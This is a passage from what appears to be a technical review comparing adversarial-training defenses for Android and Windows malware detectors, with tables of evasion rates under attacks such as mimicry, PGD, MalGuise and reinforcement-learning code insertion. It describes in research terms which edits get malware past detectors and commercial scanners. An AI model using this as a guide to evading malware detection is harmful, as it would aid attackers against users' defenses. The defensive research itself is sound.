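| Max mixture | 44.36 | 80.64 | 89.09 | 5.74 | 61.77 | 85.26 |
| Iterated max mixture | 43.36 | 69.64 | 88.73 | 1.65 | 47.07 | 83.45 |
| Mimicry x1 | 88.91 | 90.27 | 94.18 | 75.39 | 82.48 | 83.68 |
| Mimicry x10 | 71.82 | 74.27 | 81.18 | 49.13 | 60.71 | 59.94 |
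| Mimicry x30 | 66.45 | 70.64 | 74.27 | 39.94 | 52.48 | 53.68 |

AT-MaxMA again does much better than a network trained against one attack, particularly on Malscan, where the iterated max mixture gets nearly all malware past AT-rFGSM. AT-MaxMA also has no particular weakness to l-infinity PGD in this test, unlike AT-MA in 2020.

PAD-SMA raises accuracy under the iterated max mixture by another 19 points on Drebin and 36 on Malscan. Under mimicry with 30 guides, it is less than four points better than AT-MaxMA on Drebin and about one point better on Malscan. With ten guides, AT-MaxMA does slightly better on Malscan. PAD-SMA therefore makes gradient searches much less successful but leaves most of the weakness to mimicry.

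### False alarms and retraining against mimicry

The malware detectors had these error rates without an attack, in percent. The figures for PAD-SMA leave out its adversary detector:

| Defense | Drebin: false positives | Drebin: false negatives | Drebin: F1 | Malscan: false positives | Malscan: false negatives | Malscan: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN | 0.45 | 3.64 | 96.45 | 2.73 | 1.87 | 97.73 |
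| AT-rFGSM | 3.43 | 2.36 | 87.18 | 5.49 | 0.84 | 96.96 |
| AT-MaxMA | 3.11 | 1.73 | 88.46 | 8.84 | 0.39 | 95.65 |
| PAD-SMA | 2.36 | 2.45 | 90.43 | 8.58 | 0.42 | 95.75 |

On Malscan, PAD-SMA wrongly flags about 86 of every 1,000 benign apps, compared with 27 for the undefended network. Its F1 is only two points lower because about half of the apps are malicious. With Drebin's ratio of benign to malicious apps, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 75% for PAD-SMA and 90% for the undefended network.

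Li and colleagues also tried to make PAD-SMA more resistant to mimicry on Drebin. Raising β₁, the weight of altered malware in training the malware detector, from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under mimicry x30 from 74.27% to 85.27% but lowered F1 without an attack from 90.43% to 78.06%. In a separate trial, ten more passes of training on mimicry x30 increased accuracy under that attack to 83.64%, again with some loss of accuracy on unaltered apps. Resistance to mimicry therefore depends partly on which attacks the defender trains against, but with these features, increasing it substantially reduces performance on unaltered apps.

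### Counting "not sure" as a catch

The published accuracies count "not sure" as a success, as ICNN's results show. ICNN uses the ordinary network as its malware detector, and that network catches none of the malware under the max mixture. ICNN still scores 96.64% under the oblivious version, so nearly all of that score must come from apps that only the convex network flagged.

This way of counting is reasonable if an analyst examines the flagged apps or an app store holds them back, but too generous if they reach users anyway. The comparison also favors PAD-SMA slightly, because AT-MaxMA has no option to flag apps. A defender could add one by sending the apps that AT-MaxMA labels "benign" with the least certainty for review.

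In 2025, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested PAD-SMA on Malscan in two modes. In *deferred* mode, they excluded every app that the adversary detector flagged. In *conservative* mode, they counted those apps as malicious. When their σ-binary attack ignored the adversary detector, it evaded PAD-SMA only 3.32% of the time in conservative mode. In deferred mode, 96.68% of the samples were excluded and all the remaining samples evaded the malware detector, so the adversary detector provided all the protection in this test.

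PAD-SMA's false positive rate, the share of harmless apps it flagged as malware, was 10.43% in conservative mode and 7.86% in deferred mode, which excluded 4.56% of all apps. AT-MaxMA's rate was 9.61%.

On Drebin, the adversary detector seems to flag mostly malware, even without an attack. Li and colleagues measured accuracy after removing every flagged app, including those that the malware detector had labeled malicious. With the threshold set to flag 5% of validation apps, this raised PAD-SMA's accuracy on the test apps from 97.63% to 97.99% but lowered its F1 from 90.43% to 88.61%. If 5% of the test apps were also flagged, these figures imply that about three quarters of the removed apps were malicious. PAD would then return "not sure" for at most about 14 of every 1,000 harmless apps, compared with the 50 that the threshold alone would suggest.

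### What caused the improvement

Unlike AT-MaxMA, PAD-SMA has an adversary detector and trains against the stepwise mixture instead of the max mixture. On Drebin, it also gives altered malware ten times as much weight in training the malware detector (0.1 instead of 0.01).

The weight could explain PAD-SMA's small advantage over AT-MaxMA under mimicry on Drebin. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained 11 points against mimicry x30, three times the gap between the two defenses. However, PAD-SMA has a lower false positive rate than AT-MaxMA on Drebin, so it didn't gain robustness there simply by labeling more apps malicious.

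Malscan gives a cleaner comparison because both defenses use a weight of 0.01 and their malware detectors have similar false positive rates. The 36-point gap under the iterated max mixture must come mainly from the adversary detector, the stepwise mixture, or both. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's oblivious test suggests it comes from the adversary detector, since the malware detector caught nothing by itself. ICNN's performance collapses under adaptive attacks, which suggests that the adversary detector needs adversarial training to be useful.

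Two further experiments would help separate these effects: training a single network against the stepwise mixture, and training both of PAD's networks against the max mixture. Without them, PAD-SMA's results don't show that the stepwise mixture is a better training attack than the max mixture.

### Accuracy against the worst attack on each app

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report accuracies above 83.45% against 27 attacks. But an attacker who can try several methods needs only one that works on a given app. In this invented example, each attack evades detection with a different app:

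| App | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Caught under all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evades | Caught | Caught | No |
| 2 | Caught | Evades | Caught | No |
| 3 | Caught | Caught | Evades | No |
| 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Yes |
| 5 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Yes |
| **Accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** | **40%** |

The detector scores 80% against each attack, but an attacker who tries all three gets three of the five apps past it, so its *worst-case accuracy per sample* is 40%. This measure is 100% minus the max error that Tramèr and Boneh defined. It cannot exceed the lowest single-attack score, and it can be much lower if the attacks succeed on different apps.

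Li and colleagues did not report PAD's accuracy against an attacker who can use either the iterated max mixture or mimicry x30 on each app, but their scores for each attack alone set limits on it. Accuracy is highest if the attack that succeeds less often works only on apps where the other also works. It is lowest if the two attacks succeed on as few of the same apps as possible.

| Defense | Drebin | Malscan |
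|---|---|---|
| AT-MaxMA | 40–70% | 0–47% |
| PAD-SMA | 63–74% | 37–54% |

PAD-SMA probably does better, but the ranges overlap on both datasets, so these scores don't prove that it does or show by how much. Adding more attacks could only lower the limits. To settle the question, a tester would have to record which apps each attack gets past the detector.

A max mixture can overstate worst-case accuracy, even for the attacks it contains. On Malscan, PAD-SMA caught 85.26% of the malware under the max mixture but 84.87% under l1 PGD alone, one of the mixture's three attacks. The mixture keeps the version of each malware sample with the highest combined score, L − λψ, and the adversary detector may flag that version even when another would have passed. A tester can avoid this by keeping any version that gets past both networks.

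### Later tests of PAD-SMA

In *MalPurifier*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) compared PAD-SMA with their own defense, which tries to restore an app's original features before classifying it. They used Drebin and a set of Androzoo apps from 2021. Under the adaptive iterated max mixture, PAD-SMA caught 77.83% of the Drebin malware and 40.41% of the Androzoo malware. AT-Adam, which trains against a single attack, caught 45.83% and 14.94%. PAD-SMA therefore also outperformed single-attack training on the newer apps, although it missed more than half of the malware there. Zhou and colleagues did not test AT-MaxMA or mimicry.

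PAD-SMA was again the slowest defense to train, taking about six hours on Drebin and more than eight on Androzoo. The ordinary network took about ten minutes or less.

MalPurifier itself caught 95.08% and 97.44% of malware under the iterated max mixture. On Drebin, however, it caught more malware under adaptive l1 PGD (99.72%) than without an attack (95.08%). An attack that makes malware easier to catch is not working as intended, so these tests may overstate how well MalPurifier would resist a stronger adaptive attack.

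Jafari and Shameli-Sendi put PAD-SMA through a much harder test. Their adaptive σ-binary attack gives each network its own loss and its own margin to reach, so that a large success against one can't make up for a failure against the other. It limits the number of changes by adding a penalty proportional to

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where δᵢ is the change to feature i and σ is a small constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a fully changed one, so the sum approximates the number of changes while still having a gradient. The table gives attack success rates on Malscan, in percent, with "not sure" counted as a catch:

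| Defense | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| ICNN | 94.75 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 4 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

With no limit on the number of changes, PAD-SMA is two points harder to evade than AT-MaxMA, but both fail on nearly all malware. With limits of 10 and 50 changes, AT-MaxMA is clearly harder to evade, and its false positive rate is slightly lower. ICNN's results match the undefended network's, so its adversary detector provides no measurable protection against this attack.

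A stronger search explains part of the difference from the 2023 results. Li and colleagues ran adaptive l1 PGD for 500 steps, and it evaded PAD-SMA about 15% of the time on Malscan. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran 10,000 steps and tuned the attack to each defense, and it evaded PAD-SMA 69.14% of the time. Against AT-MaxMA, the success rate rose only from about 28% to 32.76%. The two teams' copies of each defense may differ, but the comparison suggests that the original l1 test greatly overstated PAD-SMA's robustness.

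Other attacks reversed the ranking, evading PAD-SMA less often than AT-MaxMA. The l2 version of PGD evaded PAD-SMA 79.90% of the time and AT-MaxMA 91.75%. For mimicry, the rates were 67.20% and 83.09%. PAD-SMA may therefore be the better choice against attackers who make many changes, and AT-MaxMA against those who can make only a few.

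## Combining attacks on Windows detectors

Li and Li tested their mixtures and ensembles only on Android apps, and the tests of PAD also used Android data. Most of the Windows experiments described so far, from Al-Dujaili and colleagues to *StratDef*, used vectors of features. Many Windows detectors read the file itself instead, and researchers have trained some of them on malware altered by attacks that keep it working. One team trained a network on three such attacks together, and it was much harder to evade than networks trained on only one. Another team studied attacks that change the file and attacks that take gradient steps on the detector's input, but didn't train any network on both together.

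### What Windows detectors read

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows detectors that read programs in different ways. Some use features chosen by experts, such as header fields, imported functions and the frequency of each byte value. Others read the raw bytes. MalConv, a common example, takes in about two million bytes and learns a list of eight numbers to represent each possible byte value. A third kind treats the file as a grayscale image, with byte values setting the brightness of the pixels. Other detectors read a program's *control flow*, a map of which pieces of code can run after which.

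With the 0/1 vectors of the Android studies, a gradient attack and a real edit can often produce the same input, because both switch features on or off. This is much less likely with images. Suppose that a detector reads only the first four bytes of a file and shows each as one pixel:

| Change | Pixels | Largest change in any pixel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 80, 200, 40 | 0 |
| PGD, limited to 2 levels of brightness | 12, 78, 202, 38 | 2 |
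| Replace one byte | 10, 80, 35, 40 | 165 |
| Insert a byte at the start | 0, 10, 80, 200 | 160 |

PGD changes every pixel of an image slightly. A program with nearly all its bytes changed almost certainly won't run, because the bytes encode its instructions. Edits that keep a program working usually change fewer bytes, but can change each by any amount, and an insertion also moves all the bytes after it.

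The vectors of most edited programs lie outside a box that allows only small changes to each pixel. This undermines the usual argument for training in feature space, which is that if no vector in the box evades the detector, the detector also catches every program whose vector lies there.

### Training on three attacks that edit the file

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv against three attacks that keep the program working. In-place replacement (IPR) rewrites instructions in equivalent forms, displacement (Disp) moves code to another part of the file, and the Kreuk attack adds bytes that never run. All three are white-box attacks that use the detector's gradient to choose their changes.

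The main obstacle was time. IPR took an average of 4,424 seconds per file in earlier work. One pass through the training data needed about 220,000 altered files, which would have taken 31 years to produce at that speed. Lucas and colleagues cut the searches from as many as 200 rounds to ten or fewer, made the code faster, and ran more than 140 attacks at once on 13 servers, which reduced the time for a pass to between one and ten days.

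They first tested whether training on random edits would be enough. Training on random displacement lowered Disp's success rate from 90% to 78%, while training on gradient-guided displacement lowered it to 13%. Training on random IPR edits didn't help.

For the combined network, they divided the altered files evenly among the three attacks. This is closer to averaging than to the max strategy.

A follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), compared the most robust network from each kind of training. The tests used 100 malicious files and searches of up to 200 rounds. The table gives evasion rates in percent, with Disp and Kreuk allowed to enlarge the file by 5%. It also gives the share of unaltered malware that each network caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the estimated processor time for training.

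| Trained against | IPR | Disp | Kreuk | Unaltered malware caught | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 99 | 95 | 96 | |
| IPR | 7 | 88 | 94 | 96 | 341 |
| Disp | 13 | 11 | 71 | 93 | 117 |
| Kreuk | 19 | 80 | 50 | 87 | 6 |
| All three | 13 | 21 | 33 | 91 | 173 |

Each network trained on a single attack missed at least 71% of the malware under at least one of the other attacks, while the combined network missed at most 33% under any attack tested. The combined network is therefore much stronger against an attacker who can choose a method. This comparison includes a separate network for each attack in the mixture, which the tests of AT-MA did not.

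Some protection carried over from one attack to another, though unevenly. Training on Disp halved IPR's success rate and also helped against Kreuk, while training on IPR did little against Disp or Kreuk. Lucas and colleagues point out that Disp and Kreuk both fill continuous stretches of the file with bytes chosen to mislead the detector, so a network that learns to discount such stretches becomes more resistant to both.

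Disp and IPR evaded the combined network more often than they evaded networks trained on each attack alone, though shorter training searches may explain part of the gap. Averaged over three limits on file size, Disp evaded the combined network 14% of the time, compared with 9% for a network trained only on Disp. For IPR, the rates were 13% and 7%. The lower figures match those for networks trained on searches of up to ten rounds, whereas the combined network trained on at most five. With five rounds, the rate for training on Disp alone was 13%, so adding the other attacks made almost no difference against Disp. Kreuk evaded the combined network 21% of the time, compared with 30% for the network trained only on Kreuk, probably because the Disp examples helped.

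These rates are for one attack at a time, and Lucas and colleagues did not report the worst case per file.

The combined network caught 91% of unaltered malware, five percentage points less than the original network, mostly because of the Kreuk examples in its training. Lucas and colleagues had limited the Kreuk additions in those examples to 1% of the file size. When they trained a network on additions of up to 5%, it caught only 17% of unaltered malware and became easier to evade. Li and Li's advice to train on the largest possible set of changes would have worked very badly here.

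The combined network also gained some resistance to edits it had not seen in training. When a separate tool altered the malware in other ways, such as renaming or adding sections of the file, the combined network caught 49% of it, compared with 23% for the original network. Some of the tool's edits occasionally break the program, so some of the altered files may not have been usable attacks.

### Training files that don't have to run

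Most of the computation in this training goes into keeping the altered files working. In 2024, Lucas and colleagues dropped that requirement. Their method, GreedyBlock, finds the parts of a file that most influence the detector and overwrites between one and five continuous blocks with misleading bytes. The altered file usually won't run, but the network can still learn from it. They altered only one file in each training batch and added *dropout*, which blanks out random parts of the input and of the network's later layers during training so that the network doesn't rely on a few bytes.

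The best GreedyBlock network had evasion rates of 10% for IPR, 16% for Disp and 17% for Kreuk, with Disp and Kreuk at their 5% limit. It beat the combined network against all three attacks, caught 96% of unaltered malware, and took about 11 processor-days to train instead of 173. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favor because it was the best of 375 networks with different settings, and Lucas and colleagues picked it using the same attacks and 100 files they used to score it. All three attacks also follow the gradient, so gradient masking could explain part of the result.

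An earlier version of the method, Greedy, scattered the misleading bytes across the file. After training with Greedy, the network caught only 76% of unaltered malware, and Disp still succeeded 79% of the time. GreedyBlock differs from Greedy in several ways, so grouping the bytes may not fully explain the difference in results. But the difference fits Bostani and colleagues' Android tests, where training tended to help more when it changed the same features as the later attack. Training examples apparently don't have to be working programs, as long as their changes resemble those of a real attack.

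### More attacks without more variety

Adding attacks to the training set doesn't guarantee new information. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) studied malware families with very few known samples. For each family, Rullo altered five samples with 11 attacks, retrained the last part of MalConv on the altered samples, and tested whether the detector recognized ten other samples from the same family.

For a family called Vflooder, the original detector caught one of the ten. Training on five files from one attack raised this to all ten, while training on 49 files from another raised it only to four. When Rullo pooled the 55 files from three attacks that had each raised it to four, the detector still caught four. Most of the 49 files fell in a small region of the detector's internal representation, so they were largely repetitive. In Al-Dujaili and colleagues' tests, networks trained on a larger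 number of distinct vectors also did better.

Pooling all 11 attacks worked better. It matched Rullo's own method, which generates artificial training points inside the network, on 18 of 23 families, but it raised the false positive rate above 10% for three families. Each family had ten test samples, all new malware that no attack had altered, so the results provide little evidence about resistance to evasion.

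Rullo also criticizes earlier studies of adversarial training for testing only on the attacks used in training, citing the 2023 study by Lucas and colleagues as an example. But that study also tested each network against the other attacks.

A defender who can't run several attacks may soon be able to download the results. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released nearly 78,000 altered Windows files from five attack tools, with at most one version of each original. In the larger of the two groups, 98.35% of the files evade EMBER, a detector based on engineered features. EMBER had already missed about 58% of the original malware in that group, so the attacks account for only part of that rate. Training on these fixed files takes less computation than generating new examples for every batch, but the files can't adapt to a new detector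 as it learns, so they may soon become too easy.

### A detector that adapts to new malware

Malware changes over time, so a detector trained on last year's samples gets worse. AdvDA, a Windows detector from 2025, deals with this by retraining on a large set of older files and a small set of recent ones. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Adrian Li, Akil and Bertino tested whether adversarial training could protect it.

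AdvDA reads each file as an image and has three parts. A *generator* turns the image into 512 numbers, a classifier uses these to label the file, and a *discriminator* tries to tell from them whether the file is old or recent. The generator and classifier train to minimize

L(old files) + λ₁ · L(recent files) + λ₂ · Ω,

where L is the classification loss and Ω is higher when the discriminator can separate old files from recent ones. Lowering Ω makes the two groups look alike to the classifier, so that what it learned from old malware carries over to new malware. λ₁ is 0.5 and λ₂ is 0.02.

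The older malware dates from March to May 2024. Li, Akil and Bertino retrained the detector with 500 labeled files from July and tested it on files from August. They repeated this month by month until they had tested it on files from December, for a total of five test months.

The Windows experiments used two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD had full access to the network and changed the brightness of each pixel in the detector's input image by up to 2 or up to 8 levels out of 255. MalGuise edits the program itself, rearranging its control flow without altering what it does, and uses only the detector's score to guide its search. It could enlarge a file by at most 5%.

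Eight of the nine configurations were defenses, which all trained on altered versions of the recent files. The PGD defenses left the old files unchanged, altered them to raise the loss, or altered them to move the network's prediction as far as possible. The MalGuise defenses either left the old files unchanged or ran MalGuise on the old malware too. The table gives evasion rates and the share of unaltered malware caught, both in percent, and the training time for each monthly update. The PGD column uses the same size of change as in training. For the three configurations that didn't train on PGD, both sizes of change gave the same result.

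| Trained on | Old files | PGD evasion | MalGuise evasion | Unaltered malware caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Unchanged | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 | 0.24 |
| PGD, 2 levels | Unchanged | 28.6 | 15.0 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
| PGD, 2 levels | Raise loss | 3.2 | 13.8 | 66.6 | 0.90 |
| PGD, 2 levels | Move prediction | 3.7 | 11.6 | 69.0 | 1.08 |
| PGD, 8 levels | Unchanged | 79.5 | 14.1 | 58.8 | 0.71 |
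| PGD, 8 levels | Raise loss | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 | 0.90 |
| PGD, 8 levels | Move prediction | 15.6 | 14.8 | 60.1 | 1.08 |
| MalGuise | Unchanged | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 | 0.76 |
| MalGuise | MalGuise | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 | 18.40 |

Training a detector on the same attack used to test it worked well. The best PGD defense against small changes lowered evasion from 100% to 3.2%, and training on MalGuise lowered that attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of detection.

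Altering the old files was essential against PGD but not worthwhile against MalGuise. It lowered MalGuise's success rate by another two percentage points, to 3.2%, but the detector then caught less than a third of unaltered malware. Each update also took 77 times as long as without a defense, and almost all of that time was spent attacking the old malware.

The lowest evasion rate can therefore be misleading, because it counts only malware that the detector catches before it is altered. Multiplying the share of malware each detector catches by the share that then fails to evade it gives a rough estimate of how much it would catch under MalGuise: about 61% with no defense, 66% after training on altered recent files, and 30% after altering the old malware too. The true figures may be lower, since Li, Akil and Bertino measured evasion only on malware that all nine configurations had caught (54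 to 541 files per test), which is the easiest to detect.

### Training on one attack doesn't help against the other

Both detectors trained on MalGuise failed completely against PGD, as did the undefended one. MalGuise evaded the six detectors trained on PGD between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, and the undefended detector 12.9% of the time. Each of these rates varied by about 7 to 14 points from month to month, so the differences among them mean little.

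Failing against MalGuise matters more than failing against PGD, because MalGuise produces working programs. PGD finds an evasive image, but probably no working program produces that image. A defender who trains only on PGD loses some detection, around ten points or more with the larger changes, and gains nothing against the more realistic attack.

MalGuise's modest success against the undefended detector is unusual, since the same attack evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time on the same malware. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that AdvDA's image network, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ordinary photographs, is not very sensitive to small local changes. But an image detector that withstands MalGuise may still fail against an attacker who can add enough to the file. Ponte and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 against attacks that overwrite or inject content, in some cases megabytes of it, and scored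 from 0 to 1 how well detection held up as the changes grew. Their ResNet-18 scored 0.01, MalConv 0.18, and a model using engineered features 0.80. None of the 30 detectors in their benchmark had gone through adversarial training, so the results don't show how much that would help.

None of the nine configurations trained a detector on both PGD and MalGuise, although the training procedure accepts any kind of altered file, so a defender could mix the two in each batch. Lucas and colleagues trained one network against three attacks, which gives some reason for optimism, but all three attacks edited the file, and two made similar changes. PGD and MalGuise have much less in common, and one small network may not be able to learn both without a further loss in detection.

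Li, Akil and Bertino propose training two detectors instead, one on each attack, and flagging a file if either one flags it. An altered file would then have to evade the detector trained on the attack that produced it, so if the rates in the table held, small PGD changes would succeed at most 3.2% of the time and MalGuise at most 5.1%. Like other veto schemes, this would produce more false alarms. Lucas and colleagues also suggest an ensemble of networks trained on different attacks, and *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* (2018), written for the AICS 2019 malware challenge, earlier proposed a vote among adversarially trained networks.

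## Whether the gains hold for working apps and new attacker capabilities

AT-MA, the Android ensembles and PAD-SMA all learned from altered feature vectors. That training is useful only if it also protects against malware that an attacker can build and run. Li and colleagues argue that it does if the defender trains against a large enough set of changes, and tests on edited apps partly support this. But attackers can find new ways to edit an app. In an experiment from August 2026, detectors that had withstood more than 90% of attacks let more than 90% through once the attacker could again use edits that had been left out of training.

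### The argument for training on a larger set

Li and colleagues represent the dependencies between features as a graph, with an arrow from each feature to those that change with it. A real attacker who changes one feature must also change the features its arrows point to, and so can reach only some of the vectors in the box. PAD does not apply this constraint during training and searches the whole box.

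Let x* be the attacker's best vector in the box, and x̃ the best one that respects the dependencies. Since x̃ also lies in the box,

J(x̃) ≤ J(x*),

where J is the score that the search maximizes. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector that resists x* also resists x̃.

The conclusion holds only if the search finds x* or something close to it. If the search stops at a vector with a lower score than x̃, the detector may never learn to resist x̃. PAD's convergence theorem was meant to rule this out, but it guarantees almost nothing at the scale of the experiments.

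PAD's scoring also weakens the argument. If J were the malware detector's loss alone, the detector would catch every version with a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, so catching x* would mean catching all the others. But PAD's J subtracts the suspicion score ψ from the loss L. Suppose that the adversary detector flags versions with ψ above 1:

| Version | L | ψ | J = L − ψ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
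| x*, best in the box | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Caught |
| x̃, best that respects the dependencies | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Evades |

The malware detector gives x* a 55% probability of being malicious and catches it. It gives x̃ 30%, and the adversary detector doesn't flag x̃ either, so x̃ evades PAD despite its lower J.

The argument also assumes that every real edit produces a vector inside the box, which isn't true of the box Li and Li used in 2020. That box fixes the features that record which permissions an app uses, but inserting a restricted system call can still switch on one of those features, which puts the finished app's vector outside the box. Li and Li found in preliminary experiments that side effects barely weakened their attacks, because most features are independent. This supports the attacks' realism but doesn't show that training covered the resulting apps.

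### Detectors tested on edited files

Li and Li also tested their detectors on apps they had edited directly with AVPASS, an automated tool for disguising Android code. The tool hid system calls, encrypted text, renamed variables or inserted junk code, and one test combined all four. None of these edits used information about the detectors.

On Drebin, even the undefended network caught more than 90% of the edited malware. On Androzoo, junk code and the combined edits were much more effective. The table gives the share of edited Androzoo malware that each detector caught, in percent:

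| Detector | Junk code | All four edits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 31.43 | 13.79 |
| AT-rFGSM | 69.52 | 34.48 |
| AT-Adam | 68.57 | 37.93 |
| AT-MA | 86.67 | 48.28 |
| ADE-MA | 98.10 | 100.00 |
| dADE-MA | 99.05 | 96.55 |

Training on vectors therefore protected against edits to actual files, and training on the mixture of attacks helped more than training on either attack alone. The ensembles did best, as they did against most strong feature-space attacks on this dataset. But the percentages in the last column are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that the test used only 29 apps. The ensembles also raised more false alarms than AT-MA and caught slightly less of the malware with hidden calls or encrypted text.

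These edits are also easier to resist than a targeted attack, since the tool made no attempt to find a particular detector's weaknesses.

### How many edited apps still worked

In 2023, Li and colleagues turned the results of three targeted attacks into real apps. They added entries to the manifest without removing any, inserted system calls, and hid some existing calls. Their system edited 1,098 of the 1,100 malicious Drebin test apps under each attack and about 2,790 of the 3,100 from Malscan. Most of the failures were packed apps, which the editing tool couldn't take apart.

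They then randomly picked 100 apps from each dataset and tried to install and run them on an emulator. Monkey, a testing tool, triggered random actions in each app. They counted an edited app as working if it showed the same activity as the original. They also examined the failures by hand because the actions were random.

| Apps out of 100 | Unedited | Mimicry x30 | Iterated max | Stepwise mixture |
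|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin: installed | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Drebin: worked | 80 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Malscan: installed | 86 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Malscan: worked | 76 | 58 | 65 | 64 |

Of the 89 installable Drebin apps, 80 passed the test unmodified and 65 (73%) passed after the stepwise mixture attack, so the attack seems to have broken about 15 of the 80 working apps, or 19%. Some of the inserted code failed Android's own checks, and some apps stopped with an error after detecting that a function's name had changed.

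The test is a fairly weak check on whether the malware still does harm. Random actions may never trigger the harmful behavior, so an app can pass even if the edits have disabled that behavior.

An earlier check by Li and Li had produced worse results. They took ten apps altered by the iterated max with GDKDE, the attack that pulls malware toward benign samples, and excluded two whose originals wouldn't run. Of the other eight, three worked, two installed but didn't run, and three couldn't be installed. Eight apps are too few for a reliable rate. If the sample was random, the true share of working apps could be anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

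Feature-space tests overstate what an attacker achieves with a single attempt, because some of the feature vectors that evade detection come from apps that no longer work. The overstatement is smaller for an attacker who can test each app before releasing it, discard broken versions and try again.

### Comparisons with commercial scanners

Li and Li also tested whether malware altered to evade their own detector would evade commercial products. They altered 800 Drebin apps using the iterated max attack with GDKDE, with dADE-MA as the substitute model, and submitted the original and altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs more than 70 scanners.

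About 99% of the original apps were flagged by at least 24 scanners, while most of the altered apps were flagged by fewer than 25. No altered app evaded every scanner. The changes barely affected Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure, but McAfee, Comodo and Symantec caught noticeably less of the altered malware.

The changes affected scanners the attacker knew nothing about, but it is unclear how much of the effect came from the attack's choice of features. Taking an app apart and rebuilding it also alters the file, and Li and Li compared the altered apps only with untouched originals. Comparing them with apps rebuilt without adversarial changes would separate the two effects. The ten apps checked for functionality came from these same 800, so many of the files that evaded scanners may not have worked.

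Li and colleagues compared PAD-SMA with individual scanners on the apps the team had edited with mimicry x30, the iterated max and the stepwise mixture. PAD-SMA did worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32 on both datasets, about as well as Microsoft, and better than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo. It caught most of the malware altered by the two gradient-based mixtures but had limited success against mimicry, as in the feature-space tests.

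The comparison favors the scanners. The attacker knew PAD-SMA's features but not theirs. The scanners also helped define the correct answers, because Malscan's labels came from VirusTotal. An app counted as malicious if at least five scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. The scanners therefore couldn't have false alarms on the benign apps, whereas PAD-SMA wrongly flagged 8.58% of them. The ranking gives a rough idea of how well PAD-SMA resists altered malware, but doesn't show that it could replace a commercial scanner.

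### Training against a learned attack

REPLICANT, the attack that McFadden and colleagues published in August 2026, inserts pieces of code from benign apps into malware. They calculated in advance which features each piece would add, so the attack can modify feature vectors using only changes that match known code edits. The malware should keep its original behavior because the attack only adds code, but they assumed this instead of running each finished app.

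REPLICANT chooses the pieces with *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns from rewards through trial and error. The network takes the current feature vector as input and selects the next piece to insert. In the white-box version, the reward is the drop in the detector's malware score. Training produces a *policy*, a rule for choosing edits that also works on malware the network wasn't trained on.

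REPLICANT's policies succeeded 78.8% of the time on average when they could keep editing each app and submit up to 20 versions of it. The rate was 43.3% when the same policies altered the malware in advance against a substitute detector. Tests that submit only finished examples, like the VirusTotal test, can therefore underestimate an attacker who gets several tries.

McFadden and colleagues then used the white-box policy to train detectors. Each round had three steps:

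1. Train a new policy against the current detector.
2. Collect every distinct evasive version that the policy finds while it is learning.
3. Add these versions to the training data and retrain the detector.

They ran 15 rounds and doubled the policy's training every five rounds, because otherwise they ran out of new examples. For comparison, they trained the same detectors against APG, an attack from Pierazzi and colleagues that greedily inserts the pieces of code that contribute most to a benign label. Both attacks could use the same pieces of code.

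The seven detectors included linear models, a random forest and several neural networks. All used Drebin features and data from Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. The table gives white-box attack success rates after training, in percent:

| Detector | Policy attack, after policy training | Policy attack, after APG training | APG attack, after policy training | APG attack, after APG training |
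|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8 | 99.9 | 10.1 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM | 8.9 | 48.4 | 9.3 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 77.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 86.9 | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 25.7 | 51.2 | 46.6 |
| DRMD | 7.6 | 86.4 | 8.8 | 12.2 |
| **Mean** | **9.9** | **62.4** | **16.3** | **35.6** |

On average, policy training protected detectors better than APG training did against both attacks, including the APG attack, which it hadn't used. Its advantage was much larger against the policy attack. Against the APG attack, a good part of the difference comes from the linear SVM, which APG training failed to protect at all. Without that detector, the averages are 17.4% after policy training and 24.9% after APG training.

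The advantage also depends on the detector. DeepDrebin, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, is the closest to the networks in the PAD experiments. Policy training helped DeepDrebin by about five points against the policy attack but did slightly worse against APG. APG still succeeded against HCC about half the time after either kind of training.

McFadden and colleagues attribute the overall result to the variety of the training examples. APG always makes the same choices against a given detector, so its examples tend to use a small group of code pieces. The policy chooses partly at random while it is learning and produces many versions of each malicious app, so a detector trained on these versions is exposed to more of the ways an attacker could evade it.

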